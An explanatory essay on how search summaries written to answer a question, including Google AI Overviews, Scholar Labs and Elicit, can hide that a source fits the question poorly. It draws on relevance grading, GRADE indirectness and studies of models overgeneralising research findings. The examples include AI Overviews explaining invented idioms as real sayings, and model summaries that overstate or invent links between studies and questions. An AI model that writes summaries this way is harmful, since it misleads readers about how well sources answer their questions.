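# How summaries written to answer a question can hide weakly relevant sources

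## Summaries of search results and the claim under test

A search engine answers a question with a ranked list of sources and a short summary of each. Readers use the summaries to decide which sources to open. Some summaries, such as the abstract of a scientific paper, stay the same whatever the question. Others depend on the question, either because the engine extracts the passage that best matches it or because a language model writes a sentence or two on how the source answers it.

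The claim is that a summary fitted to the question can make a poor source look good. For example, if a search for a question about the elderly returns a study of young men, a summary of how the study answers the question may leave out the young men, while the paper's own abstract would have mentioned them. This sounds plausible, but the classic experiment found evidence against it. In *Advantages of Query Biased Summaries in Information Retrieval* (1998), Tombros and Sanderson reported that summaries fitted to the query made readers' judgements of relevance faster and more accurate.

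### From a question to a ranked list

Here, a source is a document or passage that a system retrieves and offers as evidence for a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how systems find sources. Before any question arrives, the system splits long documents into passages and stores them in a searchable index. When a question arrives, the system may reword it, expand it or break it into parts. A retriever then scores the stored passages against it. Sparse retrieval looks for the same words, so it handles names and identifiers well but misses paraphrases. Dense retrieval converts the question and passages into lists of numbers and compares those, so it can match "seniors" with "older adults", but it is somewhat less precise. Many systems run both and merge the rankings, and a slower reranking step often reorders the top results.

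Web search adds many other signals. According to Google's guide to its ranking systems, they cover hundreds of billions of pages and include a system that scores individual passages within a page, so one section can help a whole page rank.

These scores only rank sources against each other, so the top source may still be a poor match. One example is Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews made by Ought. According to Ought's *Most important takeaways* (2022), the tool at that time fetched the titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 papers for the question's keywords, ranked them in two steps and passed on the best eight. The process described has no minimum score, so a question nobody had studied would presumably also have returned eight papers. Users had to judge relevance for themselves, meaning how far each full source helped to answer the question.

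### What readers see in place of the source

According to the information-retrieval textbook from Stanford NLP, search results include snippets, or short extracts, because few people want to open every result, and a good enough snippet lets readers do the final ranking themselves. The textbook separates static summaries, which are the same for every query, from dynamic ones, which are meant to explain why a document came up for a particular query. A static summary is neutral in the sense that it is made without knowledge of the question. Researchers also call dynamic summaries "query-biased" or "query-focused" because they are tailored to the question.

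*Presentation of Search Results* (Hearst, 2009) distinguishes standard abstracts from extracts tailored to the query. A standard abstract covers a document's main topics and may not contain any of the query's words. A tailored extract shows how the document uses those words, and may contain little else. Search engines need a page's full text to tailor a snippet, but storage costs and worries about intellectual property kept early web engines from storing it. They usually stored and showed the first few sentences instead, whatever the query. Tailored snippets became standard once Google began to keep whole pages.

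According to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*, the same page may now get different snippets for different searches. Sometimes Google instead uses the "meta description", which the site's owner writes in advance. This description is neutral as defined above, but it is hardly impartial, and Google compares it to a pitch.

Summaries can also be extractive, copying sentences from the source, or abstractive, putting the content in new words. Hahn and Mani (2000), in *The Challenges of Automatic Summarization*, illustrate this with Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. A neutral extract might open with "Four score and seven years ago", while an extract for someone interested in the Civil War would include the sentence about being engaged in a great civil war. An abstract would describe the speech as commemorating the soldiers who died in the battle.

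In simple extractors, tailoring amounts to one term in a sum. For each sentence or other unit of text U, the program computes

Weight(U) = Location(U) + CuePhrase(U) + StatTerm(U) + AddTerm(U)

and keeps the units with the highest totals. The first three terms reward a prominent position, phrases such as "in conclusion", and words that are unusually frequent in this document. The last rewards words that also occur elsewhere, for instance in the title or in the user's query. Giving more weight to the query's words tailors the extract.

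Hahn and Mani also separate summaries by purpose. An indicative summary alerts readers to a source they can then read, and an informative summary replaces the source. In practice, readers can treat an indicative summary as an informative one. Hearst gives the example of a search on how to keep cheese from going mouldy, where some of the extracts already contained suggestions, so readers didn't need to visit the page.

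Search engines long preferred extracts, which the Stanford NLP textbook calls easier and safer than generated sentences. Language models have since made abstractive summaries readable and easy to produce, but a model that writes its own sentences can also add claims that aren't in the sources. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, write ten overviews, each covering the top five results of a search for social-science literature. Their prompt forbade deductions and interpretations, but three raters still found fault with five of the ten overviews. In three cases, the model had guessed at a connection between a result and the query. One rater attributed this to the prompt, which asked the model to relate the results to the query. A second model, Llama 4 Scout, made no such guesses, though eight of its ten overviews had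 other errors. The study shows that this kind of error occurs, but it gives little evidence of how often, because it used only ten queries and two models well behind the current ones.

### Tools that explain how a paper answers the question

Google Scholar Labs, which Google launched in November 2025, produces tailored summaries as its main output. Yuan, Verstak and colleagues announced that it would briefly describe how each paper helps to answer the user's question. Google (2025) gave a sample question about the effect of caffeine on short-term memory.

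In *Scholar Labs Early Review*, the librarian Tay worked out much of the tool's procedure by testing it for a day. In one test, it ran 11 searches. It then evaluated the results in order and usually paused after classing ten papers as relevant. Users could ask for more, up to 50 relevant papers or 300 evaluated results. The tool replaced the usual snippet with generated text on each paper's relevance.

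A filter like this should help readers, and Tay's first impression was that few irrelevant papers got through. But if the same evaluation both admits a paper and supplies its description, a wrongly admitted paper will probably come with a description of why it belongs.

In August 2026 Google Scholar added Quick Read, a short presentation of a single paper "focused on your query" (Google Scholar, 2026). It has sections for answers, approach and considerations. The considerations section lists caveats, so a poor fit between the paper and the query could at least appear there.

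Ought, the maker of Elicit, had run into a version of the problem by 2022. Elicit's results table had a column headed "Answer to your question", which a model filled in from the abstract alone. Ought renamed it "Takeaway from abstract" because the old heading "sounded too strong". The prompt behind some of the other columns told the model to try to answer, and to reply that the paper did not mention the matter only if it really did not know. This instruction seems likely to make the model more inclined to find an answer.

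### When a model reads the sources

The reader of a retrieved source may be a language model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from sources that a search step has put in its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, had a retriever find the chunks closest to a question, and had a generator write an answer from the question and those chunks. On one standard set of questions, their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer, so a correct answer does not prove that the sources fitted the question. Tang and colleagues describe later "agentic" systems, in which the model chooses when to search and what to search for. Some systems also summarize the retrieved text before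 giving it to the model, which puts the model in much the same position as a person reading snippets.

### An invented example

Suppose someone asks, "Does creatine improve memory in older adults?" The search returns a paper with the following abstract. The paper and its results are invented.

1. Creatine has been proposed as an aid to memory in older adults.
2. We tested whether it offsets the effects of sleep loss.
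3. Forty men aged 19 to 28 took creatine or placebo for seven days and then stayed awake for 24 hours.
4. Reaction time was 8% faster with creatine than with placebo.
5. Digit span, a memory test, did not differ.

This study is weak evidence for the question because the participants were young and had gone a night without sleep, and the one memory test showed no benefit. A difference between what the question asks and what the source covers is a mismatch if it weakens the source as evidence. Here are four summaries, also invented, that a search tool might show.

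| Summary | Type | Text | Participants' age | Memory result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Neutral | In 40 sleep-deprived young men, creatine quickened reactions but did not change digit span. | Given | Given, under the name of the test |
| A | Tailored | Creatine improved cognitive performance compared with placebo. | Missing | Missing |
| B | Tailored | Creatine may support memory in older adults. | Missing; the text suggests older adults | Missing; the text suggests a benefit |
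| C | Tailored | Does not study older adults; in young men, memory did not improve. | Given | Given |

Anyone who reads N learns that the participants were young men, but only a reader who knows that digit span measures memory will learn that memory did not improve. A is defensible if reaction time counts as cognitive performance, but a reader interested in memory will easily assume that it covers memory too. B restates the abstract's opening sentence, which is background and not a finding of the study. An extractive summary could mislead in the same way by copying that sentence word for word, since it contains "creatine", "memory" and "older adults".

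A and B conceal the mismatch, which a reader could see in the source or in a neutral summary but not in the tailored one. A reader who judges the paper relevant because of A or B, when the full paper is not relevant, has made a false acceptance. Tailoring need not conceal anything, however. C is just as closely tailored, and it is arguably the most useful of the four summaries for this question.

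### The claim as five premises

Spelled out, the claim has these parts:

1. Readers rely on the summary and often do not open the source.
2. Tailoring can drop the details that show a mismatch.
3. A neutral summary would keep those details.
4. Readers therefore accept more weak sources than they would with neutral summaries.
5. The usual automatic checks miss this.

The first four carry the argument about readers. The fifth would explain why the people who build a search tool might not notice.

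For casual searching, the first premise looks fairly safe. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a result in 15% of visits to Google result pages without an AI Overview (a generated answer at the top of the page). On pages with one, they clicked on a result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the Overview in about 1%. The data are observational, so they cannot establish that Overviews caused the drop, although the gap remained after controlling for query length and form. People also have good reasons not to click, for instance when they only want a date. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), an experiment with yes-or-no health questions, participants visited few pages and gave fewer correct answers when an AI Overview was wrong.

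Researchers choosing papers may well behave differently. Schott and colleagues had 30 participants use an academic search engine with and without AI summaries. The participants rarely expanded the summaries, and they clicked on only slightly fewer results when summaries were available.

The invented abstract shows that the second premise can hold, but not how often it does in real tools. The third premise is less secure than it looks, because it assumes that abstracts are good. *Less is More* (2026) collects evidence from biomedical research that abstracts leave out information, report harms incompletely and give numbers that disagree with the full text. Some also contain "spin", wording that presents the findings more favourably than the results justify. If the creatine abstract had omitted the participants' ages, a summary made from it could not have included them.

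The result of Tombros and Sanderson is the main obstacle to the fourth premise, though some indirect evidence fits it. Hearst reports a study by Clarke and colleagues of 10,000 pairs of neighbouring search results in which the lower result drew more clicks than the one above it. The lower results were more likely to show a match for every query term in their summaries. Summaries that repeat the question's words therefore seem to attract readers, but a click is only a decision to look further, and a reader who opens a bad source can still reject it.

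The fifth premise depends on what the checks measure. A common measure is faithfulness, the share of a text's claims that its source supports. Summary A makes a single claim, and a checker that counts reaction time as cognitive performance would find support for it in the abstract's fourth sentence.

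## What counts as a mismatch between a question and a source

The creatine paper in the invented example is on the right topic but contains almost no evidence on whether creatine improves older adults' memory. People who evaluate search engines have long had to decide whether sources like this count as relevant, and their answers have sometimes differed.

### On the topic, or an answer to the question

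Many standard test sets come from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs every year. Assessors judge the relevance of documents that competing systems have found. Under the traditional rule, given in NIST's *Data* (2000), an assessor imagines writing a report on the topic and judges a document relevant if the report would use any part of it, however small. *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation* (2002) describes this threshold as very low, because a single sentence that bears on the request is enough.

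The rule lets in many weak sources. *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC* (Sormunen, 2002) describes a project that reassessed documents for 38 TREC topics using finer grades of relevance. The project found that about half of the documents TREC had counted as relevant were only marginally so.

Later TREC evaluations used four grades. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) sets out one scale for short passages and another for whole documents.

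| Grade | Passage | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perfectly relevant: dedicated to the query, with the exact answer | Perfectly relevant: dedicated to the query and worthy of a top position |
| 2 | Highly relevant: has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other text | Highly relevant: has substantial information |
| 1 | Related: seems related but does not answer the query | Relevant: has some relevant information, perhaps very little |
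| 0 | Irrelevant: has nothing to do with the query | Irrelevant: has no useful information |

When a measure needs a yes or no, a grade 1 document counts as relevant but a grade 1 passage does not. NIST's *2020 Deep Learning Track* (2020) emphasizes this in a note, but researchers still apply the scale differently. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) counted grade 1 ("Related") passages as relevant. In the official 2020 labels they list, 14.7% of passages have grade 2 or 3 and another 17.0% have grade 1, so their choice more than doubles the share of relevant passages.

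The creatine abstract would probably get grade 1 on either scale. That grade means "not relevant" for a passage but "relevant" for a document, so a reader who accepts the abstract makes a false acceptance only on the passage scale. The passage scale suits the claim about summaries better, because the claim concerns sources that share a question's topic without answering it.

Recent TREC evaluations also lean towards the stricter view. In the evaluation described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026), a document that only touches on the topic earns zero points, the same as an irrelevant one. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, split each request into parts and graded a source from 0 to 4, mainly by how many parts it answered. Their prompt for automatic grading rules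 out mere mentions. Some research on RAG uses a similar test, called "sufficient context", which checks whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question.

### How GRADE lowers certainty for a poor fit

Relevance grades show how much of an answer a source contains, but not why it falls short. Medicine has more detailed terms for the reasons. The GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates the certainty of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and "indirectness" is one reason to lower the rating.

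The current guidance, *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), defines indirectness as a mismatch between the question and the best available evidence in population, intervention, comparison or outcome (PICO). *GRADE guidelines* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) listed four forms of indirectness. The patients, the intervention or the outcomes may differ from those of interest, or no study may have compared the treatments head to head. *Core GRADE 5* leaves missing head-to-head comparisons to a separate kind of analysis.

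A reviewer writes down the four elements of the question, then compares them with what the investigators did in each study, which may differ from what they planned. For each substantial difference, the reviewer judges how likely it is to change the treatment's effect substantially. If such a change is likely, the reviewer lowers the rating by one level, for instance from high to moderate, or sometimes by two.

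Two-level reductions mostly apply to evidence on surrogate outcomes, which are measurements that stand in for what patients care about. Early trials of new treatments in severe kidney disease, for example, measured calcium and phosphate metabolism, although patients care about fractures and heart attacks. Guyatt and colleagues would lower that evidence by two levels. Bone density probably predicts fractures better, so evidence based on it might drop by only one level.

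The same guidance rates the likelihood that each kind of difference will matter as low for population, intermediate for intervention, substantial for comparison when a new drug enters a field that already has an effective one, and high for outcome. Relative effects are usually similar across groups of patients, whereas treatments that improve a surrogate often show less benefit than expected in trials that measure the outcomes patients care about.

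This complicates the simplest version of the claim about summaries, because leaving out the participants' ages will often be harmless. However, GRADE's ratings concern the effects of treatments. A study of young men would be close to useless for estimating how common a disease is among the elderly.

### Seven kinds of mismatch

People also ask search engines questions that have nothing to do with treatments, so we need three kinds of mismatch beyond GRADE's four. The examples for population and intervention come from MAGICapp's *How to rate indirectness*, and those for comparison, outcome and date come from the 2025 guidance.

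| Kind | Question | What the source covers |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Does oseltamivir prevent avian flu? | Trials against seasonal flu |
| Intervention | Does screening by colonoscopy prevent deaths from colon cancer? | Trials of screening for blood in the stool |
| Comparison | Is a new blood-pressure drug better than the best existing one? | Trials against atenolol, from a class of drugs already known to be inferior |
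| Outcome | Does a treatment for kidney disease prevent fractures? | Trials that measured calcium and phosphate metabolism |
| Date | Do the antibody drugs of 2021 still save covid patients? | Trials from before the omicron variant |
| Entity | Does creatine improve memory? | A study of creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys |
| False presupposition | What does the saying "You can't lick a badger twice" mean? | Pages about other sayings |

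GRADE treats a mismatch in date as a form of the other kinds. In the antibody case, the population had changed because patients were catching a different variant. The original trials had found fewer deaths with the drugs, and the World Health Organization had recommended them. Laboratory tests then showed that the antibodies neutralised omicron far less well, and the guideline panel recommended strongly against them without any new trials. A reader could not have found this mismatch from the trial reports alone, because they predate the change, and their dates could at most have prompted a check.

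Other mismatches are hard to see because the source lacks something. In *Less is Less*, Kazai, Mitra and colleagues (2022) asked assessors to rate Bing search results twice, first from the title, web address and snippet, and then from the full page. In 72% of the cases where assessors lowered a rating, they could not highlight any text on the page that explained why. The main reason they gave in those cases (76%) was that words from the query were missing. All the snippets were tailored to the query, so the experiment cannot show whether neutral ones would have done better.

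### False presuppositions and invented idioms

A question can also assume something untrue, in which case no source can answer it as asked. In April 2025, people noticed that they could type an invented phrase into Google, add the word "meaning", and get a confident explanation from its AI Overview. The best known was "You can't lick a badger twice", which, according to the Overview, meant that you can't trick someone a second time. A reporter for Android Authority got similar explanations for other made-up phrases, on a results page that also reported no match for the exact words (*Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?*, 2025). The blogger Willison got an explanation for "A swan won't prevent a hurricane".

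Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* traces the error to the assumption that the made-up phrase was an established saying. The AI's explanation is a reasonable guess at what the words would mean if someone used them, but the question was about a saying that didn't exist.

A cited source does not necessarily answer the question. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes a search for "milk the thunder meaning". The Overview cited an article on odd English phrases that explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" separately but did not include "milk the thunder". A later search for the same words brought up entirely different sources.

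Google replied that its systems look for the most relevant results even for "false premise" searches, and that it sometimes shows an Overview to give context. It had already changed its extracted answers for such queries in 2022, and now said it had limited Overviews where the web has little relevant information.

The problem had changed by late 2026 but had not clearly gone away. In October, *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, 2026) showed that Overviews still appear when Google can't match any page. For one random string, the Overview suggested that the input was a typo or random typing, which at least alerts the user that something is wrong. In other cases it tried to answer. Schwartz's examples looked like typing errors, which are presumably easier to recognise than a fluent but non-existent saying, so they don't show whether Google would still treat the badger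 saying as real.

### Hard cases for the definition

A source is mismatched when it differs from the question in a way that weakens it as evidence, but it can still be relevant. One team of reviewers asked whether mechanical heart valves cause more bleeding than tissue valves in patients on dialysis. Mechanical valves, unlike tissue valves, require long-term blood thinners. The evidence from studies of dialysis patients was of very low certainty, so the reviewers turned to five randomised trials of warfarin, a blood thinner, in other patients. Bleeding was about three times as frequent with warfarin as with placebo. The reviewers lowered the certainty rating because the trials covered a different population, but it was still moderate, higher than the rating for the dialysis studies.

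A reader is therefore right to accept the warfarin trials as relevant. But a summary that left out who the patients were could still do harm, because the reader would trust the result too much.

A document that is mostly about something else can still match the question. Suppose a long report on food in care homes has one paragraph on a creatine trial among the residents. The report is relevant under TREC's traditional rule, and NIST's *2022 Deep Learning Track* likewise counts a document as relevant if any passage in it is. There is no mismatch, because the paragraph fits the question and the reader can ignore the rest. A neutral summary of the report would probably leave the trial out, so a tailored one would be much more useful. But the paragraph may depend on details given elsewhere, such as which residents took part, so checking for a mismatch can still require reading the whole report.

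A null result is not a mismatch either. A good trial that finds creatine has no effect on memory in older adults answers the question of whether it helps. But some null results come from studies that barely tested the question. In one trial that Guyatt and colleagues discuss, 901 adults at a stop-smoking service received the drug nortriptyline or a placebo. After a year, 11% of the nortriptyline group and 9% of the placebo group had quit, a difference that chance could explain. Only 59% of the nortriptyline group were still taking the drug four weeks after their quit date. The trial is therefore indirect evidence on whether nortriptyline works for people who take it, and arguably direct evidence on what happens when a service offers it. Whether there is a mismatch depends on which of these the reader asked about.

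Readers' queries also leave out part of what they want to know. For the TREC evaluation that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, the organisers built longer requests out of clusters of short queries. "Are professional athletes overpaid?" became part of a request about sport's effects on society, which covered inclusion and the business side of sport. A page about inclusion in sport answers part of the longer request, though it does not match the short query. Lawrie and colleagues paired some problem statements with two different descriptions of the person asking. Their relevance grades depend only on the problem statement, so a source gets the same grade whichever person is asking.

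The practical standard for judging a mismatch is the typed question, since that is usually all a search tool has. This standard will sometimes overstate the harm of a mismatch. For example, someone with a general interest in creatine and the brain loses little by opening the study of young men, even if it doesn't match their question. Researchers running an experiment on summaries can avoid this ambiguity by telling participants exactly what the imagined reader wants to know.

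### Classifying the creatine paper

The men in the creatine paper differ from the people in the question in age and in having lost a night of sleep. By GRADE's usual reasoning, the age difference matters less than it might seem, unless there is a biological reason to expect creatine to act differently in older people. The lost sleep is more worrying, because creatine might help an exhausted brain and do nothing for a rested one. The men took creatine for seven days, so the intervention is a partial mismatch if the reader has months of supplements in mind. The placebo comparison fits. The question has no entity mismatch or false presupposition, but "*Why* does creatine improve memory in older adults?" would have a presupposition problem because it assumes that creatine does.

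Whether the source matches the question depends on the result. Digit span tests memory, so it fits the question, at least if the reader does not mean everyday memory. Its null result is a finding, not a mismatch. Reaction time does not fit, yet summary A relies on it alone. Under GRADE, that is probably a more serious fault than omitting the men's ages.

### When a summary conceals a mismatch

A tailored summary conceals a mismatch if three things are true together:

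1. The mismatch is in the source, where a careful reader could see it.
2. A neutral summary of the source shows it.
3. The tailored summary does not show it.

The second condition avoids blaming tailoring for details that the abstract itself leaves out. Comparing summaries of similar length is also fairer, because a full abstract has more room for details than a single line.

Summaries A and B meet all three conditions, since neutral summary N mentions both the men's youth and their lack of sleep. C fails the third condition for age because it states that the study did not include older adults. But like A and B, it omits the lack of sleep, so it still hides that mismatch. It therefore makes sense to apply the test to each mismatch separately.

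Fabrication is a different fault, in which a summary makes a claim that the source does not support. "Creatine improved memory in older adults" would be a fabrication if it described this paper. A and B contain no fabrication, if reaction time counts as cognitive performance. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the cited source. That figure does not measure concealment, because the other eight claims could accurately report sources that fit the question badly. One summary can have both faults. The "milk the thunder" Overview gave a meaning that its cited article did not contain. It also hid that the article was about other phrases, which a plain description could have shown.

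Poor retrieval happens before the summary is written, when a system returns a weak source although better ones exist. If the summary describes that source openly, the reader can see that it is weak and move on to the next result. Better retrieval would reduce the number of mismatches, but it cannot remove them all. If nobody has tested creatine in older adults, for example, even a perfect search will return studies of other age groups.

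## How writing for the question can conceal a weak match

A summary tailored to a question can hide a poor match between the question and the source, even if every word in the summary is true. In the simplest case, a program makes the summary by picking sentences out of the source, without writing anything new.

### Choosing sentences by the question's words

For their 1998 experiment, Tombros and Sanderson built a program that gave every sentence in a document a query score:

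Query score = (number of question terms in the sentence)² / (number of terms in the question)

They believed that a sentence with more of the query's words probably contains more of what the user wants to know. If the query's words for the creatine question are "creatine", "memory", "older" and "adults", the five sentences of the invented abstract score as follows.

| Sentence | Question terms | Query score |
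|---|---|---|
| 1. Creatine has been proposed as an aid to memory in older adults. | 4 | 16/4 = 4 |
| 2. We tested whether it offsets the effects of sleep loss. | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Forty men aged 19 to 28 took creatine or placebo … | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 4. Reaction time was 8% faster with creatine than with placebo. | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 5. Digit span, a memory test, did not differ. | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The background sentence scores 16 times as high, although the study is about something else. Counting "improve" as a fifth term would lower the scores slightly but not change their order.

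Squaring the count favours sentences that contain several of the question's words. Background sentences often do, because they introduce a topic in the same general terms that people usually search with. Sentences about methods and results tend to contain specific details, such as "men aged 19 to 28", or pronouns. Sentence 2 scores zero partly because it refers to creatine as "it". Details that would reveal a mismatch are especially unlikely to score, since they concern people, treatments or outcomes that the question did not mention.

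The formula also doesn't account for what a sentence means. "No study has tested creatine for memory in older adults" would also score 4, and would be an excellent warning. Extraction can also expose a mismatch when a word has two senses. Someone searching for the planet Mercury will see that a sentence about thermometers is irrelevant, and Tombros and Sanderson said their summaries helped in this way. The creatine case is harder because the words in sentence 1 mean what the reader intended.

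The full program added other scores to the query score. It gave extra weight to words from the title, section headings, the first two sentences of the document, and clusters of frequent words. In an article of 25 to 40 sentences, a word had to occur at least seven times to count as frequent, and the program adjusted this threshold for longer and shorter texts. By that rule, a word would have to occur five times in the creatine abstract. "Creatine" occurs three times, so clusters would add nothing to the score.

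Tombros and Sanderson had tuned these settings on 50 Wall Street Journal articles, where the opening paragraph carries much of the news. In a scientific abstract, the extra weight for the opening further favors the background sentence. If the invented paper were called "Reaction time after sleep loss", sentences 2 and 4 would gain, though probably not enough to catch up with it.

The length of the extract matters at least as much. The program printed 15% of a document's sentences, up to five. For a five-sentence abstract, it printed only one sentence, which was the misleading one. A three-sentence extract would have to contain sentence 1 and two others, and any two of those would mention the lost sleep, the men's ages or the unchanged memory score.

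A short extract can also mislead without being tailored to the question. A program that shows only the first sentence of every document would print the same misleading line. One that shows the first three sentences, like the standard display in the 1998 experiment, would include both the lost sleep and the ages.

### From a specific finding to an apparent answer

A model that writes new sentences has more ways to obscure a mismatch between a source and the question. The table starts from a fair summary of the creatine paper and makes one change at a time.

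| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | In 40 sleep-deprived men aged 19 to 28, reaction time was 8% faster with creatine than with placebo, but a memory test did not differ. |
| Leave out the limits and the memory test | Reaction time was faster with creatine than with placebo. |
| Use a broader term | Creatine improved cognitive performance compared with placebo. (Summary A) |
| Borrow the question's words | Creatine, proposed as a memory aid for older adults, improved cognitive performance. |
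| Supply a link to the question | Creatine may support memory in older adults. (Summary B) |

Writers can leave out a study's limits without trying. An abstract usually states once who took part and under what conditions, and readers keep this in mind when they reach the results. The creatine abstract gives the ages in sentence 3 and the reaction times in sentence 4, so a one-line summary based on sentence 4 omits the ages unless the writer deliberately adds them.

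The broader term may lead readers to apply a claim about cognitive performance in general to memory in particular, and the summary includes no warning against this.

The version with the borrowed words is arguably worse than Summary A, although the abstract supports every part of it. It contains all four question terms and a positive result, and most readers would connect them. Summary B makes that connection explicit. The abstract's background sentence makes the connection somewhat defensible, but presenting it as the study's contribution is an invention.

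### Broad conclusions in summaries of research

Language models often drop a study's limits even when they summarize it without a question to answer. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models for *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

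The researchers classed a conclusion as generalised if it described a finding as true of a whole category (as in "parental warmth is protective"), put a past-tense result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of a treatment that "was effective in this study" being described as one that "is effective".

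Overall, the summaries had about twice the odds of containing a generalised conclusion as the original abstracts, but this varied a great deal between models. The table covers the 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already contained a generalised conclusion.

| Model | Generalised after a plain request | Generalised after a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
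| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the abstracts did. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended the Claude models, none of which differed significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet only narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064), and its rate was within one percentage point of that of ChatGPT-4.5, which narrowly met it (p = 0.047).

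Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in every model that received the request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee could only speculate about why, and compared the request to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. Lowering the "temperature", which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

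A paper can be shortened without broadening its conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee compared full medical articles with summaries of them by experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries.

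A summary can hide a mismatch by leaving out what a treatment was compared with. One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body-mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar in this group. That sentence mentions the patients and the main outcome but omits the placebo comparison. A reader who wants to know whether dulaglutide beats an existing drug could not tell from it that the trial compared dulaglutide with placebo instead.

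Other cases in the count do little harm to a reader choosing which papers to open. DeepSeek's summary of a study of weight-loss surgery changed the tense of a finding, from "was associated" with less cancer to "is associated". It still said that the patients were adults with obesity and that they were compared with people who had no surgery. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what summaries are for.

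The measure can also miss serious cases. Summary A would count as properly restricted because it is in the past tense and recommends nothing, even though it omits the participants, the lost sleep and the memory test. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor estimate of how often summaries hide a mismatch, and they could be too high or too low.

More importantly, nobody had asked these models a question about the papers, so their summaries were neutral. The models tended to leave out limits even without tailoring. This weakens the claim's central contrast between tailored and neutral summaries, because a reader who swapped a tailored summary for a neutral one by the same model might not have got the missing details back.

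### Elicit's one-sentence answers

Ought's April 2022 post *Elicit* describes a tool of the same name built around summaries tailored to the user's question. For each of the most relevant abstracts, a model wrote one short sentence on how the abstract would answer the question. Ought noted approvingly that these sentences were often more relevant to the question than any single sentence in the abstract.

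When a paper matches the question well, a summary can gain that extra relevance by combining the paper's sentences, for example by putting the participants from the methods together with the result. This doesn't work for the creatine paper, because no accurate combination of its sentences would tell a reader much about older adults' memory. A model that has learned to produce relevant sentences must then either report the poor fit or overstate the paper's relevance.

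Ought's experience suggests that the risk was real, but that its worst form was temporary. Ought first used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with a few examples in the prompt. The sentences were often irrelevant or hard to understand, and some made claims that the abstract did not support. In late 2021, Ought turned to fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task. This made the sentences clearer and more relevant but initially made the unsupported claims worse. Further rounds of training on better examples reduced those claims without making the sentences less relevant.

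In a reply under the post, Ought put the remaining misrepresentations at about 10% and called that level unacceptable. This figure is of little use for judging how often summaries conceal a weak match, because a sentence like summary A might well not count as a misrepresentation, and Ought did not report how often the papers behind its sentences were a poor match for the questions.

The training examples may contribute to this problem. According to Ought, the model learned from roughly 2,000 examples, each with a question, an abstract and a takeaway. If nearly all of those abstracts answered their questions, the model would have had little practice in writing that an abstract did not answer the question. Ought did not report what proportion of the abstracts did.

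For yes-or-no questions, another column in the results table predicted whether the abstract's answer was more likely "yes" or "no", though neither answer suits a study that tested something else. But users could also add columns for the participants, the treatment and the outcome. If the participants column had listed "men aged 19 to 28" beside the creatine paper, it would have undone much of the harm of a misleading takeaway, at least for users who thought to add it.

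Elicit, now a separate company, still summarizes each abstract to suit the user's question. According to its help page, these summaries give users a preliminary understanding of the research, simplify long or complex abstracts and help users judge whether a paper is relevant. They can help with judging relevance when a paper fits the question well, but may be unsuitable when the fit is poor, because they bring out whatever is relevant.

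The summaries have apparently improved. In an undated newsletter, Elicit reported that a new version contained errors in 88% fewer cases and took better account of users' queries. So accuracy and tailoring can improve together, unlike in the first round of fine-tuning. The newsletter did not define an error or give the starting rate. Elicit's published research has focused on unsupported claims. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) presented an automatic method for detecting such claims in summaries of academic papers. The method reached 76.2% accuracy on a standard test.

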